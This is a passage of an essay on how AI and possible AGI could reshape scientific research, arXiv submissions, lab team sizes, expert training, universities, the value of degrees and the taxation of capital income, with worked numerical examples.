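AI may also affect which questions scientists ask. Most respondents said it had made research in their field broader and more ambitious, but about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) finds a similar conflict between what is good for a scientist's career and what is good for science. Scientists have good reason to choose projects where AI makes quick progress likely, but if everyone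 does so, questions with little existing data get less attention.

### Too many papers

Papers have become so much easier to write that readers and moderators can't keep up. arXiv, the website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before journals review them, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. According to Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, it received 40,363 in September 2026, and these generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Volunteers do much of the moderating. Boboris explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how many papers one person could write, and moderators had to restrain only the few people who went far beyond it.

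On 1 October, arXiv capped submissions at two per person per month as a stopgap, and rejected papers count towards the limit. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on moderators' time rather than on how much science people are doing. A scientist whose AI agents run analyses overnight can get from one question to the next in days. Avasthi considers this human science as long as people choose the questions and judge the results.

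A cap of two papers a month allows someone to submit two careless papers but not three good ones. However, moderators can't tell which papers are good without reading them. The cap also limits each person's submissions, not the total, so 25,000 people could still submit 50,000 papers a month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that October's total was a record 42,152.

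The more serious consequence for academics may be that publications become weaker evidence of a researcher's ability and effort. Hiring committees have long relied on this evidence, partly because papers took so long to write. If anyone can produce a competent paper in a day, committees will need other evidence.

### Better than most professors?

The political scientist Alexander Kustov argues that AI already does social science tasks better than most professors. His claim doesn't extend to the best professors, and it concerns individual tasks rather than whole careers. A professor who is slower than AI at cleaning data, writing code and summarising literature may still be the only person who knows why a survey in a particular country went wrong.

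*Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?* (Grossmann 2026) discusses an experiment that gives Kustov some support. The political scientist Andy Hall used AI to design and carry out an extension of one of his own papers in an hour, then compared the result with an extension done by hand. Such work can take a research assistant weeks. But an extension starts with a question that has already been chosen and a method that reviewers have accepted, so it skips the steps where Epoch AI found models weakest.

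Epoch's results don't refute Kustov either. Much of Epoch's work resembles quantitative social science, and the models fell short of Epoch's standard, but the average professor may also fall short of it.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as social science. *Is AI taking over social science research?* (2026), a blog post from a qualitative researcher's perspective, complains that people who work with numbers dominate the debate. An anthropologist who has spent a year in a village has information from people who trusted her, and no model was trained on it. The post doubts the early hope that AI would even out the differences between academics, since those who know which tool to use for which task will gain more. But it agrees with Kustov that requiring researchers to disclose AI use isn't viable.

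*AI All The Way Down* raises a different objection, which would apply even if Kustov were entirely right. It describes a scenario in which AI systems choose questions, find or simulate data, analyse them and write up the results for AI reviewers. The papers they approve then become training data for the next project, and there is too much material for people to evaluate. Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, notes that researchers already hope to simulate human data as well as gather and analyse it. But simulated voters can't show whether real voters have changed their minds, so someone eventually has to ask real voters, although an AI system could do this.

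### The rise and fall of the research team

If AI does the assistants' work, research teams should shrink. However, cheaper research might lead laboratories to do so much more of it that they hire additional people. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, combines the two effects in a model in which a laboratory's output is

output = C^(1 − β) × X^β

C is the judgment of the professor who leads the laboratory, and X is execution, meaning the experiments, code and calculations that turn ideas into results. The exponent β measures how strongly output responds to execution. AI takes over a growing share of the execution tasks at a fraction r of an assistant's cost. Execution becomes cheaper, so the laboratory buys more of it, but assistants do a smaller share.

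If AI can eventually do all the assistants' tasks and r is below β, the team grows until AI does the following share, and shrinks after that:

s = (β − r) / (β(1 − r))

With Fourie's benchmark values, β = 0.6 and r = 0.1, the turning point comes at about 93 percent. The table applies the model to a laboratory that starts with four assistants. The last column changes one assumption by keeping the laboratory's total spending on assistants and AI fixed.

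| Share of tasks AI does | Assistants in Fourie's model | Assistants if spending is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 9 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 19 | 2.9 |
| 93% | 26 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The middle column shows growth only because the laboratory spends far more as research gets cheaper. A company that sells its discoveries might do that, but a professor with a fixed grant can't, so the professor's team shrinks from the start. Many academic laboratories are probably closer to the last column, unless governments pay for more research as it gets cheaper.

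Fourie also makes testable predictions. If adoption eventually becomes complete, teams whose work AI can do entirely should be largest around the middle of 2028, with a 90 percent range from 2027 to 2029. Fourie bases these dates on the assumption that AI will progress at research tasks much as it has at software tasks. If adoption levels off somewhere between 80 and 100 percent, the size of these teams peaks in only half of the simulations.

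Teams in fields that need many people for physical work should peak later or keep growing. Fourie scored 3,600 abstracts from 30 fields for how much physical work the research involved. Algebra and theoretical computer science scored zero, while organic chemistry scored above 0.9. At the benchmark values, a field's teams eventually shrink only if fewer than 7.4 percent of its tasks need a person. Seven fields, including political science, are below that threshold, and economics is 0.1 percentage points above it.

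Fourie followed 2,279 senior researchers through 36,186 preprints and found that by the end of 2025 AI hadn't detectably changed the number of authors per paper. This is weak evidence against the model, because few researchers had adopted the relevant tools by then. Even in early 2026, only 20 percent of quantitative social scientists in one survey regularly used coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs on their own. Author counts are also an imperfect measure of hiring and doctoral places, because fellowships can pay for students no laboratory needs.

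Fourie's own paper shows what the end of the process might look like. Fourie, its only author, created it with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, then checked every result. But the paper's model assumes that the leader's judgment always stays human. AGI could supply that judgment too, which would make the leader as unnecessary as the assistants.

### Who would become the next expert?

Professors learned their judgment by doing the kind of work AI is now taking over. A doctoral student who spends months cleaning data learns how data go wrong, and years later can quickly spot a result that is too good to be true. Fourie warns that automating assistants' work could therefore reduce the supply of judgment, the one input his model treats as fixed.

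Laboratories have paid for this training partly because students were useful while they learned. In an invented example, a student costs $50,000 a year and does work worth $40,000, so the net cost of training is $10,000. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, that net cost rises to $45,000. Each laboratory then has a reason to let others train the next generation. The fall in hiring of young office workers fits this pattern, though nobody has shown that the same is happening in universities.

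Mathematics students could run out of thesis problems. A good thesis problem is unsolved but within a beginner's reach, and a model might solve such a problem from a single prompt. Students could still solve it for practice, as chess players study positions that a computer evaluates better than they do. But a doctorate normally requires an original result, so universities would need another way to judge whether a student had become a mathematician.

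The shortage of experts would appear slowly, since someone who finished a doctorate this year may work until the 2060s. How much it matters depends on what AI can do by then. If AGI arrives, research could continue without new human experts, although people would be less able to tell whether the machines' work was sound. The worst case for science is AI that does nearly all the assistants' tasks for decades but still needs experienced people to direct it, because laboratories would stop training the people they depended on.

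Governments could address this by paying for research training, as they already do with fellowships. Medical schools likewise train students in skills that a hospital could get more cheaply from a qualified doctor, because patients will need doctors later. AI might also shorten the apprenticeship. Fourie cites evidence from Hao and colleagues that scientists who adopt AI reach project leadership earlier, but this may only mean that ambitious young scientists are quicker to adopt it, and leading a project early doesn't prove good judgment.

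### Growth without scientists

Restrepo extends his model of an AGI economy to science by letting machines do research as well as production. Better technology raises what every unit of compute can produce, but ideas get harder to find as technology advances. In the long run, raising the level of technology by 1 percent takes about b percent more research effort, where the number b measures this growing difficulty.

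If the compute available for research grows at a rate g, technology therefore grows at g/b. Output is technology multiplied by the compute used in production, which also grows at g, so the growth rates add up:

growth of output = g + g/b = g(1 + 1/b)

With compute growing at 30 percent a year and b, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, equal to 3, technology grows by 10 percent a year and output by 40 percent. Using all compute for research would give growth of only 10 percent, and using none would give 30 percent, which is why the economy uses only part of its compute for research. If ideas got harder to find much faster, with b at 10, output would grow by 33 percent.

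Without AGI, research effort in this kind of model can grow only as fast as the number of scientists, so technological progress eventually depends on population growth. Machines remove that limit, and progress could continue even if the population shrank. Restrepo doesn't expect explosive growth, because growth would keep accelerating without limit only if the growth of compute did too.

Human scientists would still add to the total, but less and less. If they supplied 1 percent of all research effort and then stopped, technology would be about a third of a percent lower than it would otherwise have been, assuming b is 3.

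The need for experiments may considerably slow the replacement of researchers. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can replace any scientific work, but finding out whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years takes ten years, unless a simulation becomes good enough to replace the trial. Without such a simulation, the bottleneck Codreanu and colleagues describe would limit growth for some time, and the people who run trials would be needed for longer than the people who analyse them.

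Restrepo is less certain that growth needs his profession. He writes that "even the work of academic economists may prove supplementary", because it is unlikely to become ever more valuable. Being inessential to growth might help economists keep their work, since supplementary work is the kind that machines might never take over.

The price of compute would still cap what an economist could earn. A machine needs little compute to run a regression. If it could also write an economics paper with a few dollars' worth, economists could keep the work only by accepting very low pay or by finding someone who wanted a human economist. However, professors' salaries don't simply follow the market value of their papers. Taxpayers, donors and students pay them for a mixture of things, and many professors also earn money by teaching.

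### Is the aim answers or understanding?

Restrepo's equations count knowledge by what it adds to output, regardless of whether any person understands it. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued that human understanding matters a great deal. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that their declaration came a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics.

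The declaration, which appears in full in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), accepts that AI can solve major problems. But it objects that the main aim was always to improve understanding, and a solution was a sign that this had happened. A famous problem was useful because nobody could solve it without new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. If AI companies treat problems as benchmarks, they can produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb the ideas, and "the crucial human transmission chain between mathematicians would be lost".

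The Riemann proof, released ten weeks later, illustrates this. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, several independent checks confirmed it within a day. But the proof was 17 million lines of code, which would take about 590 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day. A 76,000-line version followed five days later and would take under three days at the same speed, though nobody could understand it that fast. So everyone knew the hypothesis was true well before most mathematicians could have understood why.

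Not all mathematicians share the medallists' view. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, explained publicly why he hadn't signed. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who thinks the objections "will not age well". Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that the meaning of understanding has changed before. For example, the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians may have to work as a community to interpret what AI produces, as they already do with difficult human work.

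Nguyen's answer would leave mathematicians with plenty to do for now, but it might not after AGI, which could also simplify proofs, write textbooks and answer students' questions. The medallists say that AI's ideas need willing mathematicians to become "fully alive", but AGI might explain those ideas to students better than mathematicians could.

A machine can't understand something for a person, though, any more than it can enjoy a meal for them. If people still want to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true, some of them will have to study the proof, and they may prefer to do it with others who care about the same question. This would be research in an older sense, closer to scholarship than to discovery. It would need little compute and few people, so an economy growing at around 40 percent a year could easily afford it. But mathematicians would have to persuade taxpayers or donors to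 pay for human understanding that was no longer needed to get results.

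## Would universities still have something to sell?

Universities would probably still have something to sell after AGI, but a degree might no longer lead to better pay, which is a large part of what students buy now. The effect on universities would depend on how much people would pay for everything else universities do.

In 1963 Clark Kerr, the president of the University of California, called the postwar American research university a "multiversity" because it did so many jobs. It taught students, granted credentials, did research, trained people for professions and gave the young a place to grow up. Nils Gilman, a former associate chancellor at Berkeley, revived the term in 2026 in Persuasion's *The University As We Know It Is Finished*. He argues that these jobs stayed together because they relied on the same tools, such as lectures, problem sets and written exams. Those tools worked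 until students could easily fake the thinking behind an answer.

### Taking the bundle apart

An AI chatbot can explain a concept such as entropy at any hour, as often as necessary and at whatever level the student needs. But the political scientist Kevin Munger points out in *Saving Academics from Themselves* that if universities only supplied information, the free online courses of the 2010s would have replaced them. Students also have to practise, and AI makes practice easier to avoid. Ithaka S+R, a higher-education research organisation, cites a study of students using ALEKS, an online learning program. The study found that generative AI reduced the time students spent on mathematics problems that AI could solve, and that they also retained less.

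*2 in 3 Harvard Professors Say AI Has Negative Impact* (Whitford, 2026) reports on a student newspaper's survey of more than 460 members of the arts and sciences faculty. Nearly two-thirds said AI had harmed their courses, up from 42 percent a year earlier. For now, AI probably raises the value of a teacher who can get students to do the work themselves. AGI could also get them to do the work, if they were willing to let a machine push them.

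Credentials are in more immediate trouble. Gilman thinks the term paper no longer works as a test, because a student can now produce a plausible one in twenty minutes. He expects universities to rely on oral and handwritten exams instead. Half-hour oral exams for 200 students would take 100 hours. But students still have to go to a university to get a degree. Hollis Robbins, in *Universities would prefer not to*, compares this monopoly to that of the Victorian Post Office, which controlled the telegraph lines and dismissed the telephone because it had plenty of messenger boys. The monopoly could keep degrees in demand for years after employers can no longer learn much from them.

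Research brings universities prestige as well as money from governments and companies. American universities and colleges spent more than $108 billion on it in the 2023 financial year, according to Ithaka S+R. AI makes much of this work cheaper, and AGI could replace the people who do it. Research could also move to companies, which already produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024. Gilman sees no compelling reason to keep research and teaching in the same institution once information costs almost nothing.

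Professional training keeps its value only while the profession is hiring, though it might gain value before AGI. Ithaka S+R cites a finding by the consultancy PwC that the entry-level jobs most exposed to AI are now seven times more likely to require skills once expected of senior staff, such as leadership. If AI takes over the work through which junior employees used to learn judgment, employers may want universities to provide that experience.

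The passage to adulthood is the hardest part of the bundle for AI to replace. According to Gilman, students say that relationships and belonging matter most to them in college. In the 1960s more than four-fifths of American freshmen said that a major goal was to "develop a meaningful philosophy of life". That share halved over the next two decades, but it might recover if people no longer studied to get jobs. However, Gilman calls universities' reliance on campus life an evasion, because families pay for what happens in the classroom. He expects independent residences to offer the coming-of-age part separately, and a residence without professors would be cheaper.

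### Skills or a signal?

Economists have two main explanations for why graduates earn more. In the human capital account, students learn skills that make them more productive. In the signalling account, which Michael Spence formalised in 1973, a degree shows employers abilities that the graduate already had.

Suppose half of all job applicants can produce $60,000 worth of work a year and half can produce $40,000, but employers can't tell them apart. Spread over a career, getting a degree costs the more productive applicants the equivalent of $12,000 a year, and it costs the others, who find studying harder, $25,000. If employers pay graduates $60,000 and everyone else $40,000, the more productive applicants gain $8,000 a year by getting a degree, while the others would lose $5,000. Only the more productive applicants enrol, so a degree is a reliable signal of productivity even if nobody learns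 anything.

Now suppose AI writes the essays, and the cost of a degree for the less able half falls to $15,000. Studying would leave them $5,000 better off, so they get degrees too. Employers can then no longer use a degree to identify abler workers, and have no reason to pay graduates more than the average of $50,000. AI could therefore make degrees useless as a signal of ability long before it could do graduates' jobs.

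Under either account, graduates would lose their extra pay if machines did skilled work more cheaply than people, because employers would have no reason to pay more for the skills or the signal. In Restrepo's model, a degree would then raise pay only if it led to work that machines need more compute to do.

The two accounts differ more about the years before that. If degrees mainly teach skills, demand for them should fall with skilled pay, but if they are mainly signals, demand could rise because people competing for fewer good jobs have more reason to outdo one another. Hillman and Kirchschlaeger (2026), in *AI Lays Bare the Authoritarianism of Modern Work. Time to Rethink Education*, write that university participation in rich countries has reached historic highs while the advantage of a degree in the job market has shrunk. That fits signalling, but it may also be because students are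 slow to react or have nothing better to do when employers aren't hiring.

The long history of wages gives more support to the human capital account. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, explains most changes in American wage inequality up to about 2015 as a race between technology, which raised demand for educated workers, and schooling, which supplied them. After 1980 computers raised demand while the supply of graduates grew more slowly than before, so the pay gap between graduates and other workers widened. Katz also cites an estimate that rising education accounts for 45 percent of the growth in worldwide income per person since 1980. Signalling alone can't easily explain that, because sorting people by ability doesn't make them more able. But estimates of this kind usually start from the pay gap between educated and less educated workers, so they partly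 depend on the assumption that schooling causes it.

Even if the human capital account is right about the past, it offers little reassurance about AGI. Education could keep up with technology in Katz's race because new machines needed skilled people to work with them, whereas AGI wouldn't.

### When a degree stops paying

Suppose a degree costs $150,000 in fees and lost earnings, and raises the graduate's earnings by $20,000 a year. Ignoring interest, the degree pays for itself in seven and a half years. If AI ends the extra earnings after five years, the graduate is $50,000 short. The table treats the degree as a $150,000 investment made on graduation day.

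| How long the premium lasts | Total extra pay | Gain or loss | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $100,000 | −$50,000 | −12% |
| 10 years | $200,000 | $50,000 | 6% |
| 20 years | $400,000 | $250,000 | 12% |
| 40 years | $800,000 | $650,000 | 13% |

The last row is close to real life. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimates that the median graduate earns a return of about 12.5 percent, according to Ithaka S+R, though this varies widely with subject, cost and time to finish.

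Losing the second half of a 40-year premium hardly changes the return, because money that arrives decades later counts for little in this calculation. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's poll expects AI to outperform top professionals at non-physical work by 2050, when someone starting a degree now would have been working for about 20 years. The degree would still be an excellent investment if the premium lasted until then, but a poor one if skilled pay collapsed by the mid-2030s.

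For a student who isn't sure how long the premium will last, the degree is worth buying on average unless the chance that the premium lasts only five years is above about 75 percent. This assumes that the alternative is a premium lasting forty years, and that money could earn 5 percent a year elsewhere. The calculation is less reassuring for students who borrow, because they would still owe the money if the premium ended early.

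AI could also make degrees cheaper by reducing the earnings students give up. If $90,000 of the $150,000 is lost earnings, and nobody is hiring 18-year-olds, the real cost is $60,000. A premium that lasts five years would then be enough to cover it.

People who expect a permanent underclass might prefer to put the $150,000 into shares. At a return of 20 percent a year, it would grow to about $373,000 in five years. But few 18-year-olds have $150,000, and those who worked instead of studying would spend most of their wages on food and rent. Investing the money instead of getting a degree is therefore mostly an option for people whose parents already have investments.

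### Fewer professors or more?

Robbins, an English professor at the University of Utah, made the best-known prediction of decline in a February 2025 essay, *It's Later Than You Think*. According to Kang's *Why the Future of College Could Look Like OnlyFans* (2026), Robbins argued that AGI would require universities to cut 60 to 70 percent of their professors. Each professor would have to explain in a memo what they know that AGI doesn't, and those without a good answer would "have no place in the institution". According to the excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *It's later than you think* (2025), deans would apply a similar test to every course.

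General education courses would go first. Robbins would keep people who do original research, teach physical skills or work with sources that AI hasn't processed. The 60 to 70 percent that would be left after that is her judgment, not a calculation from data. She was writing about systems she thought were already arriving. If AGI arrived, hardly any professor could write the memo, and an expert on unscanned manuscripts could do so only until somebody scanned them.

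Kang questioned whether knowing more than AI is the right test, since people still learn chess even though computers have beaten the best players for twenty years. He also thought his daughter would need basic chemistry before she could understand the edge of the subject. Robbins answered that a good mentor would get students to the edge quickly. She said perhaps three people know as much as she does about the African American sonnet tradition. But a student would have to read many better-known poems before learning much from any of those experts.

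Robbins's account of universities today is more convincing than her number. Almost 40 percent of American students transfer at least once, which leads colleges to make their courses interchangeable, so it hardly matters who teaches them. She thinks that AI might as well teach such courses and that many students know this. She expects the big state universities to survive on football and campus life while weaker colleges close. Some students might skip universities and buy a credential from a particular professor.

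Gilman agrees that the old university is finished but expects demand for more professors. He wants them to stop lecturing and to question students in small groups, as Oxford and Cambridge tutors do. A professor who lectures to 300 students might tutor 30, so the change would take ten times as many professors. If each costs $150,000 a year, the cost per student rises from $500 to $5,000. Gilman admits that this would be difficult on a large scale, partly because the leading universities have hired people for their research and treated teaching as secondary.

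He believes the tutors' jobs would be safe because AI by its nature cannot build trust, have taste or set goals, however much compute it has. This is the weakest part of his case. If employers pay for those abilities, he is denying that AGI is possible. A student might also well come to trust a machine that had been right for three years. His argument is easier to defend as a claim about what customers want. Some students work harder for a teacher they don't want to disappoint, and they might pay for such a teacher in the relational sector even if a machine explained things better.

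### A thousand years of reinvention

Munger is more confident that universities will last. He cites a paper by the economists David Cutler and Edward Glaeser, who say universities have survived for nearly a thousand years by reinventing themselves. Oxford, which is older than the Aztec empire, still teaches students but has little in common with the institution it was at the start.

He also says that universities supply patience, which companies mostly don't. Academics have asked American voters comparable questions for decades and kept long-running records of democracy and economic growth. A company rarely has a reason to do this, and a government may be tempted to drop a survey whose results it dislikes. Tenure helps too, because professors who have it don't lose their jobs if an expensive experiment finds nothing.

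AGI could run a survey for a century, so academics wouldn't keep their jobs just because they are willing to do long-term research. But someone would still have to protect the survey from politicians and owners, and an independent university could do that with very few staff.

The thousand-year record also offers only limited reassurance, because it leaves out the universities that closed and comes from a time when all advanced teaching required a human teacher or author. Universities could also survive while losing most of their jobs. Munger himself thinks they will lose their standing unless they keep an advantage in knowledge and provide services people value. He warns that academics who try to ban AI could become "a sort of dockworkers union of knowledge".

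Ithaka S+R rejects the strongest version of Gilman's argument and expects mentoring, feedback and regular contact with professors to matter more as AI spreads. Universities could use the money they save on administration to pay for this support, or they could cut the support too. The likely danger is that students with money will get seminars and mentors while everyone else gets automated substitutes. That could happen long before AGI, and it would make education less useful to the people with the least capital.

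In AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence as a Threat to Academic Labor*, the communication scholar Ulises Mejias suggests that course catalogues identify "AI-free" courses, in which the instructor doesn't use AI to plan lessons or grade work. If students chose these courses even when they cost more, universities would have evidence that they could keep selling human teaching, but if students chose the cheaper ones, Gilman's tutors would need a subsidy.

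### Budgets, birth rates and AI

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), a professional association and union, blames university managers more than AI's abilities for the threat to jobs. Its 2025 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions*, traces the threat to the "uncritical adoption" of AI after decades of funding cuts. The association's committee argues that managers and technology companies gain power by presenting AI as able to replace people. In an AAUP survey, 71 percent of respondents said administrators overwhelmingly made the decisions about AI. Only about 500 of the 5,000 members invited replied, and those angry about AI may have been more likely to respond.

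The AAUP's December 2026 report draws on answers from more than 200 faculty members. *Unmanageable Workloads Push Faculty Toward AI Use* (Whitford, 2026) quotes one respondent whose university told librarians to use AI to make up for understaffing that was understood to be permanent. Another respondent uses Claude as a teaching assistant because the campus has no human ones. Britt Paris, who chairs the committee behind the report, calls AI a "tool of austerity".

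This seems to describe the present well. A university that is short of money can dismiss its graders and give professors a chatbot, even if the chatbot grades badly, so people can lose their jobs before AI can do them well. Universities seem to be drifting into this more than planning to replace their faculty. Whitford (2026) reports in *From AI Use to Funding Cuts* that about seven in ten provosts use AI every week, but only one in ten say their institution has a centralised AI strategy.

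The AAUP's argument would get weaker as AI improved. If AI graded as well as a person for a hundredth of the cost, students might reasonably ask why their fees paid for human graders. Faculty could still slow the change through contracts that stop universities from replacing professors, but contracts can't make students enrol. *Meeting the Moment* (Paris, 2026) describes terms that the union at Rutgers University proposed in April to give staff more control over technology and protect them from surveillance.

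Much of the pressure on universities is older than AI. American births peaked in 2007, so the number of 18-year-olds is now beginning to fall. Students and their families also now pay a larger share of the cost. On a Chicago Booth podcast, the journalist Noam Scheiber described Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis research finding that the lifetime return on a degree, after counting debt, has dropped with each generation. Ithaka S+R reports that public confidence in American higher education fell from 57 percent in 2015 to 36 percent in 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, and recovered to 42 percent by 2025, while AI was spreading.

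AI more plausibly explains changes in the job market for graduates. Hillman and Kirchschlaeger put unemployment among Americans aged 22 to 27 at 5.3 percent, and the payroll records show that employers have cut hiring of young people most in jobs exposed to AI. But changes in graduates' job prospects may take years to affect how many people apply to university.

Different causes of decline at universities would probably produce different patterns. Falling births would reduce enrolment in nearly every subject, especially at colleges that recruit locally. Cuts in research grants would mostly affect laboratories. If AI were responsible, students would probably leave subjects that lead to jobs exposed to AI, such as programming, even at universities with plenty of applicants, but would keep choosing nursing. Graders and instructors on large introductory courses would probably lose work before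 staff who supervise patients or equipment.

### The route into the owning class

Degrees have mattered for class partly because graduates could save from high salaries and become owners. In *The End Of Upward Mobility*, Milanović and Gilman describe an American elite in the top tenth of the population by pay, by income from capital and by total income. Milanović calls this combination "homoploutia", from the Greek for "same" and "wealth". About 3 percent of Americans are in all three groups, compared with less than 1 percent of Mexicans, and the American share has risen since the early 1980s.

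They each receive about $20,500 a year from capital, or more than $80,000 for a family of four, according to *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian translation of Milanović and Gilman's essay (2026). Their salaries protect them from a bad year on the stock market, and their investments protect them if they lose their jobs. About 60 percent of American households have almost no income from capital to fall back on.

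If skilled pay disappeared, the family with $80,000 from capital would lose its salary but still be among the owners. A newly qualified doctor with the same degree as the parents in that family, but with large debts and no shares, would be among the non-owners. Education would then have been a way up only for people who finished it early enough to save. Tholen (2026) similarly argues in *From human capital to asset ownership* that AI is becoming a rentier asset, one that earns income for whoever controls it, and that this changes what graduates' credentials and skills are worth.

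Moving up was already getting harder for some people. *Class Mobility in the Era of Rising Inequality* (Wodtke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that overall class mobility in the United States stayed about the same for people born between 1945 and 1990. But people from the upper and lower classes became more likely to stay in the class they were born into, while people from the middle classes moved more. Schechtl and Torche (2026) link rising local wealth inequality to falling upward mobility. Children from poor families now reach lower incomes than earlier generations of poor children did, with no comparable decline among children from rich families. AI can't have caused much of this, since most of these people grew up before it mattered.

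Exclusive universities might do well even if degrees no longer raised anyone's pay. Gilman doubts that their credentials would keep much value as social signals, but Kang thinks parents will always want to set their children apart from other people's. Imas's experiments suggest that people will pay more for something if others can't have it. A place at Harvard could remain a sign of rank and a way to meet people who own capital. But if graduates had no salaries to repay loans with, the students who could afford to attend would mostly be the children of people who already had capital.

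## How could the gains be shared?

A government could tax the income from machines and distribute the revenue, or give people part ownership of the machines. After AGI there would probably be plenty to share. The harder problems would be collecting the money from owners who can move their capital abroad and making sure later governments keep paying.

Take an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of America's, and suppose capital receives 40 percent of the income. A 20 percent tax on capital income would raise $2.4 trillion, enough to pay 260 million adults about $9,200 each. If output doubled and capital's share rose to 90 percent, the same tax would pay each of them about $41,500:

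0.20 × 0.90 × $60 trillion ÷ 260 million ≈ $41,500

Both figures assume that the government can collect the tax and that investors don't respond to it. They also assume that all the money can be spent on dividends, which is doubtful because the government would lose much of the tax revenue it now collects from wages.

### Taxes that shrink with wages

*Position* takes a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of national income:

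maximum = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable work falls when the tax on it rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46 percent of national income when capital's share is 40 percent, but less than 10 percent when capital's share is 90 percent.

Government budgets could come under pressure well before AGI. Most European countries tax labour more heavily than capital. If a country taxed wages at 40 percent and capital income at 20 percent, it would lose revenue worth 1 percent of national income for every 5 percent of national income that moved from workers to owners. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) uses real tax rates in a model of the European Union. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of the tasks in private business and 2.5 percent in public services, each at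 an initial saving of 20 percent. The economy grows by 12 percent, yet the budget deficit rises by nearly 1 percent of national income.

The deficit would grow if public services expanded as fast as people want. As people get richer, they want more health care and education, and higher wages make both more expensive to provide. If governments froze services at their present level, the deficit would shrink by 1.5 points. They could expand services by 7.3 percent without increasing the deficit, but people would want 11.3 percent. Governments could also save money by raising benefits only in line with prices or wages, but people living on benefits would then fall further behind the owners of capital.

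Countries that import their AI would do worse. Bastani and colleagues find that when foreigners own the new machines, government budgets deteriorate even if public services stay frozen, because income paid abroad escapes consumption tax and possibly capital tax. Their model assumes that every displaced worker finds another job, so it leaves out the cost of supporting the unemployed.

### The case for taxing capital

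Trammell and Patel think a steeply progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop the inequality spiral. They prefer it to a tax on spending partly because a spending tax would leave capital, and the political power that comes with it, with the same people. They argue that if a society doesn't mind who holds that power, it might as well let the state own all the capital and share out the income.

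The tax would probably slow growth more than it does today. At present, long-run growth depends mainly on better technology for workers, so a fall in saving doesn't permanently slow it. In a fully automated economy, growth would come from reinvesting the return on machines. Suppose that return is 20 percent a year and the owners reinvest half, so the economy grows by 10 percent. If the state takes a fifth of the return, the people who receive it spend it all, and the owners still reinvest half of what they keep, growth falls to 8 percent. After 50 years the economy is 47 times its original size instead of 117 times. People with no capital would still prefer the tax, because without it they would get none of the return, however large the economy became.

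A note added to the essay in January 2026 describes a flat consumption tax that would avoid this loss. The state would pay the revenue back to everyone in equal sums. If the rate is 20 percent and the average person spends $50,000 a year, everyone gets back $10,000. Someone who spends $20,000 pays $4,000 and comes out $6,000 ahead, while someone who spends $1 million pays $200,000. The tax doesn't discourage saving, because the rate is the same whether people spend their money now or in twenty years.

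Under a flat 20% consumption tax, a billionaire who spends $1 million a year pays only $200,000, and the rest of the fortune keeps growing. Nearly all capital would still end up with the most patient savers. A progressive consumption tax would take more from big spenders, but they could put off spending until a government lowered the rate.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, nevertheless favour consumption taxes once machines have displaced workers, while people still do most of the consuming. Later, AGI systems might use most of what they produce to build more of themselves, and human consumption would then be too small to tax for much revenue. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the systems directly. They compare this to harvesting, because the more people take this year, the less is left to grow. The best tax rate therefore depends on how much people care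 about the future.

Inheritance taxes might discourage saving less than taxes on the living. People seem to care less about their heirs' spending than their own, and Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that about half the money people leave is simply what they hadn't spent when they died. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances and add to small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. But the state would have to wait for people to die, which could take a very long time if medicine greatly extended life.

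They also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. If the state confiscated whatever they failed to spend, the rule would amount to a 100 percent tax on saving above a limit. People with little capital might instead need a limit on how fast they could spend it, because without wages they could never replace it.

### Capital that can leave

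An investor can't easily ship a factory abroad, but can build the next one elsewhere. Suppose someone has $100 million invested in each of two countries, one country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new money into the other. At a return of 5 percent, the investor earns $10 million in the first year, and Trammell and Patel estimate that the low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital after around a decade. At a return of 100 percent, this would happen within a year.

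Machines that wear out quickly would make this easier still. AI chips lose about 30 percent of their value a year, so an owner who stopped replacing them in the high-tax country would halve the value of those there in two years. Today a country with skilled workers can charge higher taxes because investors need those workers. But machines that needed no workers could go almost anywhere, including international waters and space. If half the capital in the earlier example left the country, the dividend would fall from $41,500 to less than $21,000.

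Countries could agree on a common tax. Rich countries have sometimes forced tax havens to cooperate. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to foreign banks that failed to report American customers. This worked partly because tax havens have small economies. After full automation, the country that attracted the most capital could soon outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. AI might help governments detect cheating and make credible promises, but Trammell and Patel call this a tenuous hope.

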